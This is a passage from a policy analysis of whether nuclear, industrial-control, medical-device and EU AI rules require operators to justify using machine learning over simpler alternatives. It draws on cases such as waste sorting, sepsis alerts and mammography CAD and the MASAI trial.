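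The three regulators, CNSC, ONR and NRC, give glove boxes as an example of a favourable trade-off. A glove box is a sealed cabinet in which workers handle dangerous material through gloves built into the wall. The regulators suggest that if AI took over this work, the risk of it damaging the box might be negligible compared with the reduction in the workers' radiation dose.

But this compares AI only with a worker whose hands are in the gloves. A remotely controlled mechanical arm might reduce the dose just as much without ML. If the operator includes that arm among its options, the AI has to be justified by what it adds to the arm, perhaps speed or fewer mistakes. The AI may still be the better choice, since remote handling can be slow and tiring, but the reduced dose alone wouldn't show that.

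Adelard also suggests using AI to check a person's work. The AI could alert an operator whenever the two disagree, and the operator would make the final decision. This might catch mistakes in monotonous tasks, though operators who come to rely on the AI could lose their skill.

### Guidance for industrial control systems

Outside the nuclear industry, the clearest statement of the necessity question is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cyber security agency, wrote this guidance with eight other bodies, including the FBI and the British, German and Australian cyber security agencies. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment, such as the pumps in a water treatment plant.

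Before adding AI to such a system, owners should compare it with other technologies on security, performance, complexity, cost and safety to assess whether it is the most appropriate solution. They should also consider whether an established capability would meet their needs before pursuing something newer and more complex. The agencies say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

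The guidance is voluntary, and the owner both makes the case for AI and judges that case. An owner who skips the comparison faces no consequences, so the burden of proof has no practical effect.

The agencies' own example shows how easily the comparison disappears. A fictional company wants to reduce the downtime and maintenance costs of an industrial generator. Its stated goal is to implement "an AI-powered predictive maintenance solution" that detects possible failures 30 days ahead. The company sets three measures of success:

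- 25% less downtime
- 15% lower maintenance costs
- a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness

The company doesn't compare the AI with any alternative, such as a vibration alarm with a fixed threshold, a chart of temperature trends or more frequent inspections. The goal already contains the solution, and Canadian courts would not accept a law's objective written that way. The company also gives no reason for choosing 30 days, although a shorter warning might be enough if spare parts arrive within a week.

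Suppose the generator is out of action for 100 hours a year and the AI system cuts this to 75 (invented figures), which meets the project's downtime target. If a vibration alarm would have cut downtime to 78 hours, the AI saves only three hours a year more than the alarm would have. The owner would have to weigh those three hours against the extra hardware, maintenance and exposure to cyberattack that the guidance warns about.

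The example lists only one risk, which is replacing equipment too early. It leaves out the opposite error, in which the AI misses a developing fault and staff who trust it cancel an inspection that would have found the fault. An owner who compared the AI with regular inspections would be more likely to notice this risk.

Other parts of the guidance could make the missing comparison possible. The agencies advise owners to set thresholds at which the plant goes back to non-AI systems, and to keep a way of returning to traditional automation or manual control. A plant that follows this advice has a working conventional system, so the owner could run it alongside the AI for a year, with the AI only making recommendations, and measure how many faults each finds.

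### When leaving ML out needs justifying

ALARP favours the safer option, whether or not it uses ML. If a trained system would take people out of danger at reasonable cost, an employer who leaves them there may have to prove that using the system was not reasonably practicable.

ONR worked through two possible uses of ML with nuclear companies in a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and companies discuss a new technology before anyone applies for approval. One was sorting radioactive waste. Workers currently identify certain items by eye and check them with gamma detectors. This process sends no waste to the wrong category, but it can expose the workers to radiation. The proposed ML system would pick out the items from camera images, and a conventional gamma detector would confirm that they were radioactive.

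The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, responsible for cleaning up Britain's old nuclear sites, estimates that autonomous sorting could remove people from harm and save more than £400 million across its sites. It also expects sorting to be more accurate, but accuracy cannot improve in a process that already makes no sorting errors.

The ML system currently detects about 80% of the items, so it would miss about one in five. As ONR describes the design, the gamma detector checks the items that the ML system has already picked out. It would catch false alarms, but missed items would get through unless another step in the process caught them. At this detection rate, the operator would have to weigh the lower dose to workers against the harm that wrongly sorted waste might do. A remotely controlled arm might reduce the dose without that harm.

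The comparison would change if the ML system became as accurate as the workers, because it would then both reduce their exposure and save money. If no remotely controlled arm or other simple device could do the same, an operator who kept people sorting waste by hand would have to justify that choice.

The other use was inspecting X-ray images of welds. The ML system would examine every image first, and a human inspector would review those with significant defects and a sample of the rest. The target is the current industry standard, a 90% chance of detecting a defect that needs action, shown at 95% confidence. Detecting 29 defects in a row would be enough to show this, by the formula for failure-free trials. However, real defects are scarce because the welds are made well.

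In this case, the expected benefit is about £20 million for a typical new power station, and the accuracy target is no higher than today's. Unless the ML system also made somebody safer, ALARP would permit but not require it. A necessity test would probably reject it, because human inspectors already meet the standard.

ONR wants operators to compare AI with other options over the system's whole lifetime. This can help the case for ML, since a system that is uncertain at first may remove an old hazard years sooner. An operator can manage the early uncertainty by starting with strict controls and relaxing them as evidence accumulates from real use. This partly solves the problem that it may be impossible to show in advance that a good detector works.

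ONR (2026) announced that the project had shown operators can safely pursue a wider range of AI uses within the existing rules. Its full report supports a weaker conclusion, that the participants, working from limited information, found no fundamental reason why the two proposals would be incompatible with those rules. Whether either would be safe enough depends on designs that the companies have not finished, and the report is not a formal regulatory position.

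Only the operator's own risks and costs count towards compliance with ALARP. An operator can't use the national benefits of cheaper or cleaner electricity to justify a riskier control system, and isn't required to install ML to achieve them. Those benefits count in other decisions, such as whether a radiation practice as a whole is justified.

A duty to adopt ML is most likely to arise through good practice. ONR expects some new techniques to eventually become good practice for meeting ALARP. If most sites sorted waste by machine without errors, an inspector could ask the remaining sites why people were still doing it. Such a duty is some way off, because ONR knows of only a few examples of AI in operational use at nuclear sites, particularly in support of safety functions. Until there are more, operators can usually point to established conventional practice if they decline to use ML, but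 have to build the case from scratch if they want to use it.

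## Medical device rules in the European Union and the United States

A manufacturer can generally sell a medical device once it has shown that the benefits to patients outweigh the risks. This net-benefit test applies to the device as a whole, so a manufacturer that uses ML doesn't have to show that the device needs it. Alternatives still affect the decision in both the European Union and the United States, mostly by setting a standard for how good the device has to be.

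Nurses can already watch for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with a fixed score. They add up points for abnormal pulse, temperature, breathing and blood pressure, and call a doctor when the total passes a threshold. A company might offer an ML program that warns staff of sepsis by looking for patterns in the same measurements and in the patient's records. In this example, 200 patients a year develop sepsis in one hospital, and the score catches 150 of them and raises 900 false alarms (all the sepsis figures here are invented).

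### Benefit and risk under the Medical Device Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), sets out its safety and performance requirements in Annex I. A device's risks must be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to the patient, and compatible with a high level of health protection. This judgement takes account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which roughly means what good current practice achieves.

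Because the fixed score is part of the state of the art, a notified body would compare the ML program with it. If the program caught only 100 patients and raised just as many false alarms, the notified body could doubt that the program's risks were acceptable when a better method was in common use. A program that caught 150 patients with 900 false alarms could pass, but a necessity test would reject it because the fixed score does the same job and staff can see how the score works.

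Annex I also puts risk controls in much the same order as TR 5469: safe design, then protective measures such as alarms, then warnings and training. The European Union requires manufacturers to change these controls if experience with the device shows a need.

The first step could arguably require a manufacturer to drop ML. Annex I requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, which it defines as reducing them without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Unlike ALARP, this definition has no exception for disproportionate cost. If the fixed score caught as many patients as the program and avoided some of its errors, an assessor could argue that the manufacturer hadn't reduced the risk as far as possible. The argument would be much weaker if the program caught 160 patients, because switching to the score would then lose some of the benefit. The manufacturer could also reply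 that the score is a different product, not a safer design of the same one. The duty to reduce risks as far as possible is the closest that the MDR's general requirements come to a necessity test, but nothing in them mentions the choice of ML.

The rules on clinical evaluation, the review of evidence that a device works and is safe, address alternatives more explicitly. Under Article 61, the manufacturer must assess the scientific literature and the results of clinical studies, and consider the alternative treatment options currently available for the same purpose. It must also specify in advance how it will judge whether the balance of benefit and risk is acceptable, given the state of the art. For the sepsis program, the manufacturer might require a detection rate of at least 75% because the score achieves that rate.

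Considering an alternative requires much less than showing that it is inadequate. The phrase "treatment options" also fits poorly with software that only gives a warning. A manufacturer could discuss other drugs and other warning programs at length and say little about a paper score. A notified body can object, and one will normally be involved because the MDR puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment above the lowest risk class.

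### When a hospital makes its own device

A hospital that trains a sepsis model on its own patient records can use it without a notified body's certificate. Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts hospitals from most of the regulation's requirements, but not from the safety requirements in Annex I. To qualify, the hospital must justify in its documentation that no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' specific needs well enough. Citeline's *EU Guidance Details When In-House Devices Are Exempt From MDR and IVDR* describes 20 pages of official guidance on this exemption.

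This is a necessity test, and the hospital bears the burden of proof. But the exemption depends on who makes the device, not on whether it uses ML. A hospital that programmed the fixed score into its own computers would have to write the same justification. A hospital that built its own ML system could also fail the test because a company already sells a good neural network for sepsis, in which case the rule replaces one ML system with another.

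The fixed score may not count as an "equivalent device". Elsewhere in the MDR, manufacturers can rely on clinical data from an equivalent device only if the two devices have similar software algorithms. If the same meaning applied to Article 5(5), a hospital with a neural network could ignore the score. The test makes more sense if it starts from the patients' needs, since a patient with sepsis needs a timely warning, whichever algorithm produces it.

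Enforcement is light. The hospital writes and files its own justification, which the national authority may ask to see. No independent assessor has to agree before doctors start using the device.

### What the reform would change

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December, would amend the MDR and the regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which are tests of samples such as blood or tissue. The Commission argued that existing rules are costly and unpredictable enough to keep some useful devices off the market.

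For medical devices, the condition in Article 5(5) would stay but become less strict. Once a hospital learned that a device on the market met its patients' needs, the European Commission would let it keep making and using its own for up to ten years. Ten years is a long time in machine learning, so in practice the hospital would have to pass the test only once. For diagnostics, the condition would disappear. LabMed, a British association for laboratory medicine, marks it as deleted in its comparison of the old and new texts.

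The proposal removes the condition only for diagnostics, as Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* explains. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* reports the removal as if it covered all hospital-made devices. A hospital would still need the justification for a sepsis program that works mainly from pulse and blood pressure, but probably not for one that analyses tissue slides.

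The proposal would also indirectly affect the choice between ML and simpler designs. It would set lighter requirements for "well-established technology devices", which have a simple, common and stable design, a clean safety record and a long history on the EU market. A basic thermometer might qualify, but a neural network probably would not, so the conventional alternative would become cheaper to certify. On the other hand, some software would move to a lower risk class, and notified bodies would check low- and medium-risk devices less.

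The proposal would also require manufacturers who label a device as single-use to explain why hospitals can't reuse it. The Commission hasn't proposed a similar duty to justify using ML, though one would be easy to write.

None of this is law yet. EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* (2026) says that in June 2026 member states supported the reform's aims but needed more work to agree a common position. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote on the reform in December. On 3 December, Parliament's health committee adopted a position that RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes as largely the Commission's proposal with certain changes.

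The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned on the same day that exemptions from the EU's AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Pharma Deutschland welcomed the committee's position in *MDR-Reform*, including its fit with the AI Act. Both organisations have an interest in the outcome, since some TÜV companies are notified bodies that charge for checks and Pharma Deutschland represents companies that pay for them.

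### Three American routes to market

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device. How it decides depends on the device's risk and on whether a similar device already exists.

| Route | What the company must show | Where alternatives come in |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market | The existing device is the comparator |
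| De Novo | General or special controls give reasonable assurance that a new type of device is safe and effective, and its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks | One factor in the benefit-risk decision |
| Premarket approval | Scientific evidence gives reasonable assurance that a high-risk device is safe and effective | The application describes them, and they are one factor in the decision |
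| Humanitarian exemption | The probable benefit outweighs the risk, without full proof of effectiveness | No comparable device may be available, with limited exceptions |

Most ML devices have used the 510(k) route, in which a company compares its new device with an existing one, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If the new device works differently, the company has to show that the difference raises no new kinds of safety question and that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. If the predicate were a computerised version of the fixed sepsis score, the company would therefore have to compare its ML program with a conventional alternative. But the program would only have to match the score, and the company could avoid that comparison by choosing another ML program as the predicate.

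Performance can also decline along a chain of predicates. Suppose the first device detects 90% of cases, and each later company tests only whether its device is no more than two percentage points worse than the one before. After five steps, the newest device could detect only 80% of cases, even though every new device passed its test. Comparing each device with a fixed standard, such as the sepsis score, would reveal the decline.

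The De Novo route is for new types of low- or moderate-risk device. In 2018 the FDA used it to authorise IDx-DR, an AI system that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the authorisation, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. The researchers had set minimum targets of 85% for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease that a test detects) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without it that a test clears). The system achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, judged against expert graders who worked from more detailed images.

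Those graders supplied the correct answers for comparison. Under a necessity test, they would also have counted as an alternative to the device, because clinics can send photographs to trained people elsewhere, as England's national eye screening programme does. IDx-DR gives an answer during the visit, which could matter a lot for patients who wouldn't come back. The developer might have shown that this benefit justified using machine learning, but the De Novo route didn't require it to.

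Premarket approval is the strictest of the three FDA pathways. The application must describe other existing ways to diagnose or treat the condition. Under FDA guidance on benefit and risk, revised in 2019, the availability of alternatives is a factor in both De Novo and premarket approval decisions. If patients have no other treatment, the FDA may accept more risk or more uncertainty. If they have a good one, a device with a small benefit and a serious risk is harder to approve. But no rule requires a new device to be better than the alternatives.

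### The least burdensome rule

Since 1997, American law has also limited how much evidence the FDA may demand. For a 510(k) decision, the agency may request only information necessary to decide whether two devices are substantially equivalent, and it must consider the least burdensome way of showing this. A similar rule applies to evidence of effectiveness in premarket approval. In *The Least Burdensome Provisions* (2019), the FDA says it aims to obtain the minimum information needed to answer a relevant regulatory question, in the most efficient way and at the right time.

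This is a kind of necessity test for the regulator. The FDA has to justify asking for a study, but the company doesn't have to justify using ML.

If the sepsis program's predicate is another ML program, the FDA can demand accuracy data from several hospitals, because the program might fail on patients unlike those in its training data. Suppose the FDA also asked for a trial comparing the program with the nurses' score, only to learn whether ML was needed. The company could object, probably correctly, that the result is irrelevant to whether the two ML programs are equivalent.

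The rule doesn't forbid comparisons or lower the standard for approval. If a program claims to reduce deaths from sepsis, the FDA may need a comparison with ordinary care to find out whether it does. The rule also has a decent justification, since every extra study delays a device that may help people, and small companies may not be able to afford one. However, a question the FDA can't ask may go unanswered until someone else pays for the research.

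### Routes where the lack of an alternative counts

Companies can ask the FDA to designate a device as a breakthrough. The device must offer more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. It must also meet one of four further criteria:

- it represents breakthrough technology
- no approved or cleared alternative exists
- it has significant advantages over existing alternatives
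- its availability is in patients' best interests

A company can therefore qualify without showing that alternatives are lacking. The designation brings faster review and more contact with FDA staff, but the device must still meet the usual standard before the company can sell it.

The EU proposal has a similar category for devices that an expert panel finds highly novel and likely to bring a large clinical benefit for such a condition, either by outperforming existing alternatives or by meeting an unmet need. These devices would get priority review, as would "orphan" devices for small groups of patients. Some older orphan devices could also stay on the market without a new assessment, because the European Commission argues that removing them would harm patients who have no other means of diagnosis or treatment.

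The American humanitarian exemption is much closer to a necessity test. It covers devices for conditions that affect no more than 8,000 people in the United States a year. The company need not prove effectiveness to the usual standard, because there may be too few patients for a large trial. But it must show that the device would not be available without the exemption and that no comparable device is available, other than devices under the same exemption or in clinical trials. The FDA also considers alternative treatments when it weighs the device's probable benefit against its risk.

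In all these cases, a company that shows there is no alternative gets an advantage, such as a quicker review or a lower standard of proof. A company that can't show this can still apply by the ordinary route. The tests also compare whole devices or treatments, so a device for a rare disease could qualify even if it used a neural network where a lookup table would be enough.

### ISO 14971 and the notified bodies' questionnaires

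Most manufacturers follow ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. They identify hazards, estimate and reduce each risk, judge the risk that remains, and keep collecting information after the device is sold. The Johner Institute (2016), a German consultancy, compared the old European rules with a draft of the MDR and noted that the draft was more closely connected to the standard.

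Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and applies controls in the same order as Annex I. If a risk still fails this acceptability test and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer can apply a net-benefit test, judging whether the device's benefits outweigh the risk.

ISO/TS 24971-2 is guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. An earlier British and American document on the same subject, BS/AAMI 34971 (2023), describes hazards such as training data that leaves out some groups of patients, models that perform well in development but badly on new patients, and staff who trust a model's output too much. A team working on the sepsis program might find that the records contain few patients under 30, test the model separately on that group, and restrict its use if it performs badly.

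This guidance on ISO 14971 helps a manufacturer find risks that a conventional analysis would miss. It can't add duties to the standard, which doesn't require manufacturers to justify using ML. It could still influence the choice indirectly, because a team that lists a dozen new hazards for a neural network and two for the fixed score may decide that catching ten more patients a year isn't worth the trouble.

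German notified bodies drew up a questionnaire for assessing AI devices, and Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, published a version in 2024. It helps assessors review the training data, the model's development and validation, and the plans for monitoring it in use. When assessors examine the choice of model, they can reasonably ask how it compares with a simpler method.

But a notified body would still have to decide under the MDR, so it would treat the answer to the questionnaire as evidence about the state of the art and the balance of benefit and risk. If a manufacturer admitted that logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had performed equally well, the notified body would have no clear ground for refusing a certificate to a safe and effective neural network, whereas Rudin's rule against opaque models would provide one.

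### Payers ask about the alternatives

A certificate lets a company sell its device, but an insurer or health service still decides whether to pay for it. Payers usually have a limited budget and an existing service to compare the device with, so they have more reason than the regulator to ask what it adds.

Medicare, the American public insurer for people over 65 and some people with disabilities, generally may not pay for care that isn't "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating illness or injury. To meet this standard under Medicare's manual for contractors, a service should be safe and effective, meet but not exceed the patient's medical need, and be at least as beneficial as an existing and appropriate alternative.

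The last condition requires a comparison with the alternative, which the 510(k) route may not. It is still weaker than a necessity test, because a service that is only as good as the alternative can satisfy it. The condition that a service not exceed the patient's need comes closer, since a payer could use it to refuse a costly program where a paper score would be enough. But that condition applies to the service the patient receives, so a hospital that used ML within a service Medicare already covers might never have to show that the ML was needed.

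In Europe, the usual method is health technology assessment (HTA), which compares a new treatment or device with existing care on its effects and often its costs. Since January 2025, an EU regulation has provided for joint clinical assessments. Member states say which patients, comparators and outcomes matter to them, and the assessors report how the new product compares. Each country then decides whether to pay. Joint assessment covers only selected high-risk devices, and the use of AI is one of the selection criteria. Much diagnostic software is never jointly assessed, so national and regional payers have to make the comparison themselves.

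The choice of comparator can greatly change the result. In an invented example, an ML program costs €5 per screening examination and finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women, or €5,000 per extra cancer. A fixed rule that sends women with dense breast tissue for a second reading costs an average of €2 per examination and finds 0.8 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or €2,500 per extra cancer. Compared with the rule, the program finds 0.2 more cancers per 1,000 women for an additional €3,000, or €15,000 per extra cancer. A payer that doesn't consider the rule might accept the program at €5,000 per extra cancer.

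### Computer-aided detection in mammography

The history of mammography shows what can happen when nobody makes this comparison early. Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs mark suspicious areas on a breast X-ray for a radiologist to re-examine. The FDA approved the first CAD program in 1998.

In an early study, *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000) ran a detection program on earlier mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. The program marked 89 of 115 cancers that radiologists had missed and that reviewers thought should have been followed up. This shows that the program could detect many missed cancers, but not that radiologists find more cancers when they use it. Radiologists also have to deal with its false marks. If a program leaves an average of two per examination,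 1,000 examinations produce 2,000 false marks, while only about four or five of the women have a cancer to find.

Medicare started paying extra for CAD anyway. Congress had provided for the payment in a 2000 act, so the ordinary "reasonable and necessary" test did not prevent it, and most American clinics adopted the technology.

Fenton, Taplin and colleagues studied 43 clinics, seven of which had introduced computer-aided detection (CAD), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007). At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this increase could have been due to chance.

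The largest study came in 2015, 17 years after the first approval. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD to 129,807 that they read without it. The images came from 323,973 women at 66 clinics between 2003 and 2009.

| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
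|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |

CAD did not improve any of the measures. The study was observational, so clinics with CAD might have differed from the others in ways that hid a benefit. To reduce this problem, Lehman and colleagues separately analyzed radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD. Their sensitivity was lower with CAD, perhaps because some looked less carefully at areas the program hadn't marked. By then CAD was costing the United States more than $400 million a year.

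In Britain, where two radiologists usually read each mammogram, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) compared that practice with reading by one radiologist using CAD. About 28,000 mammograms were read both ways. Two radiologists found 199 of 227 cancers, and one with CAD found 198. The single reader recalled slightly more women for further tests, 3.9% against 3.4%. CAD therefore looked like a possible substitute for a second radiologist in Britain, while the American studies found no benefit from adding it to a single radiologist.

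A comparison group would have been easy to arrange in 1998, because nearly every clinic still worked without computer-aided detection (CAD) and a trial could have assigned it at random. Even an expensive trial would probably have cost less than one year of later spending on CAD. By the time of the large study, readings with CAD outnumbered readings without it by almost four to one, and the researchers had to correct for differences between clinics that random assignment would have evened out.

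### The MASAI trial

Sweden tested a newer generation of software before making it routine. In the MASAI trial, described by Lund University (2026), an ML program gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The program also marked suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the program was Transpara version 1.7 and that only mammograms with the top score of 10 went to two radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

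*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the trial's first published results, covering 80,033 women, showed 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the full trial's figures as 6.4 and 5.0, an increase of 29%, with a 44% fall in the radiologists' reading workload. For every 100,000 women, that would reduce the number of readings from 200,000 to about 112,000.

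Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers doesn't by itself show that screening has improved. The main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The study included 105,934 women, 19 of whom were left out of the analysis.

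| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was not much worse, defined in advance as at most 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore passed narrowly, but the trial didn't establish that it reduces interval cancers.

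The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is roughly the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers. With AI, that is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Almost all the improvement comes from the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 found at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining 1.2 may be cancers that the next round of screening would have found, and finding them earlier could be a real gain. Others may be harmless. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but small invasive cancers can also be harmless, and the trial did not measure deaths.

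Even so, this trial is far better evidence than CAD had at the same stage. It randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to the screening Swedish women were already getting. AI-supported screening has a strong case on a net-benefit test because it did at least about as well on the main outcome with much less work, which matters to payers when breast radiologists are scarce.

The trial began recruiting in April 2021 and its main result came out in January 2026, by which point the software had changed. In the study of different Transpara versions, version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, which are harder to detect, the two versions were almost identical at 44.5% and 45.0%. The newer version may well be as good, but the trial didn't test it. Waiting for a full trial of every version would keep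 each one out of use until it was obsolete, so payers need a way to carry evidence over from one version to the next.

MASAI also leaves the necessity question partly open. AI-supported screening compared well with a conventional alternative, reading by two radiologists. But the trial changed several things at once, because the program both marked the images and selected which ones got a second reading. A fixed rule based on age and breast density could have made that selection without ML, but nobody knows how much of the reduction in readings it would have achieved or how many cancers it would have missed. Testing the rule in the original trial would have required a third group of about 53,000 additional participants, and testing it now would require another trial.

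## General AI laws and government guidance

Most general AI law and government guidance doesn't require anyone to show that a safety-critical function needs ML. The European Union's AI Act, for example, doesn't require this of the maker of a safety device, although it does require police to show that live face recognition is strictly necessary. Some of this law and guidance requires a record that somebody considered alternatives, and the rest requires safety controls on a system that somebody has already chosen.

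| Instrument | Who must show what | Type of demand | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, live face recognition | Police: the use is strictly necessary for a permitted aim | Need | They may not use it |
| EU AI Act, sensitive personal data | Developer or user: no other data would reveal and correct a bias | Need, for the data only | They may not process the data |
| EU data protection impact assessment | Organisation in charge of the data: the processing is necessary and proportionate | Need, for the data only | The regulator can ban the processing |
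| UK Ministry of Defence policy | Project team: which options it weighed, and that benefits outweigh harms | Alternatives and net benefit | The project may not get approval |
| Framework from NIST, the US standards agency | Any organisation that adopts it: it has taken non-AI alternatives into account | Alternatives | No penalty |
| White House memorandum | Federal agency: expected benefit, testing and safeguards | Benefit and controls | It must stop using the AI, unless an official grants a waiver |
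| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider: controls are in place and the remaining risk is acceptable | Controls | It may not sell the system, and may face fines |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer: the machine meets safety requirements, with outside assessment for some ML | Controls | It may not sell the machine |

### How an AI safety component becomes high-risk

The AI Act reserves most of its duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Gorenflos López (2025), in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation from the German machinery industry association VDMA, sets out two routes into that class. The first covers AI that is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, for which listed EU laws require third-party assessment. The second covers a list of uses, including safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

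*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed the Act's definition of a safety component. AI now counts as one if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The exception matters because the provider decides the intended purpose. A supplier could sell the tank monitor as an energy-saving tool, since it turns the heating down. It would still be a safety component, because it sometimes turns the heating up by mistake, which could endanger people nearby.

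### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, requires the provider to identify the known and foreseeable risks and estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, for as long as the system is in use. The provider must control these risks in the same order as under the medical device rules, starting with design as far as is technically feasible. It must also test the system against metrics set in advance and judge the remaining risk acceptable. This is an acceptability test, but the Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk.

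An assessor would have a weaker case for dropping the ML under the EU AI Act than under the medical device rules, which require risk to be reduced as far as possible. Article 9 of the Act covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the design of the AI system or through information about it. Replacing a neural network with a pressure switch would remove the AI system rather than improve its design, and would take the product out of the Act's scope.

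The other requirements concern data quality, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Public bodies that use high-risk AI must also assess its effects on fundamental rights, but the Act exempts safety components in critical infrastructure from that assessment. A water company could meet all its duties without considering a fixed threshold alarm as an alternative to machine learning.

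The EU AI Act may have made ML easier to choose. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, argued that it would allow infrastructure to use AI that IEC 61508 had "practically" forbidden, such as fault detection on railways. They expected IEC 61508 to be aligned with EU law or replaced by 2024. IEC 61508 never banned AI, but they were right that the two differ in approach. The Act regulates how developers implement AI without requiring them to justify choosing it, as the standard does for some developers.

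### Where the AI Act does require necessity

The Act bans police from using live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions. Gorenflos López says police may use it to search for victims or missing persons, prevent concrete dangers such as terrorist attacks, and identify people suspected of serious crimes. Even then, the use must be strictly necessary for one of those aims. Police also need permission from a court or an independent authority, though in urgent cases they can request it up to 24 hours after starting. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data.

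In a hypothetical case, the police want to scan faces at a railway station to find an abducted child. If they already have a reliable location for the kidnapper's phone, the independent authority that decides on such requests could refuse, because an ordinary search would probably be enough. This is a necessity test, since the police must prove that they need the scan and can be refused if they don't. The test comes from the law of proportionality, whereas EU product law presumes that a company may sell any product that meets the requirements.

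The other necessity test is in the new Article 4a. The developer of the sepsis program might want to use patients' ethnic origin to check whether the program misses sepsis more often in some groups. The developer may process such data only if the check cannot be done effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, and must record why. The developer does not have to give a written justification for using a neural network.

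### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Union postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including the limits on live face recognition |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
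| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as safety components in electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products, such as lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

In December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 9 yet, although separate duties on general-purpose models already apply. Older designs are also exempt unless the company significantly changes them. For example, a company that sells its first AI door sensor for lifts in July 2028 can keep selling identical sensors after August without meeting the new requirements.

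### Compulsory assessment under the Machinery Regulation

The 2026 amendments moved machinery out of most of the AI Act, so the main law for the press camera is now the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*. By August 2028, the European Commission must add requirements to the regulation that match the AI Act's high-risk duties.

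The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) always requires a third-party assessment for six categories of machinery. Two involve ML: safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the assessment covers only the built-in system. The manufacturer can have a notified body examine a sample of the design, approve its whole quality system, or check each unit.

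The light curtain has an easier route because devices that detect people are on a second list. Their manufacturers can assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards (which the EU recognises as showing compliance) for all the relevant requirements. Machines on neither list don't need an outside assessor.

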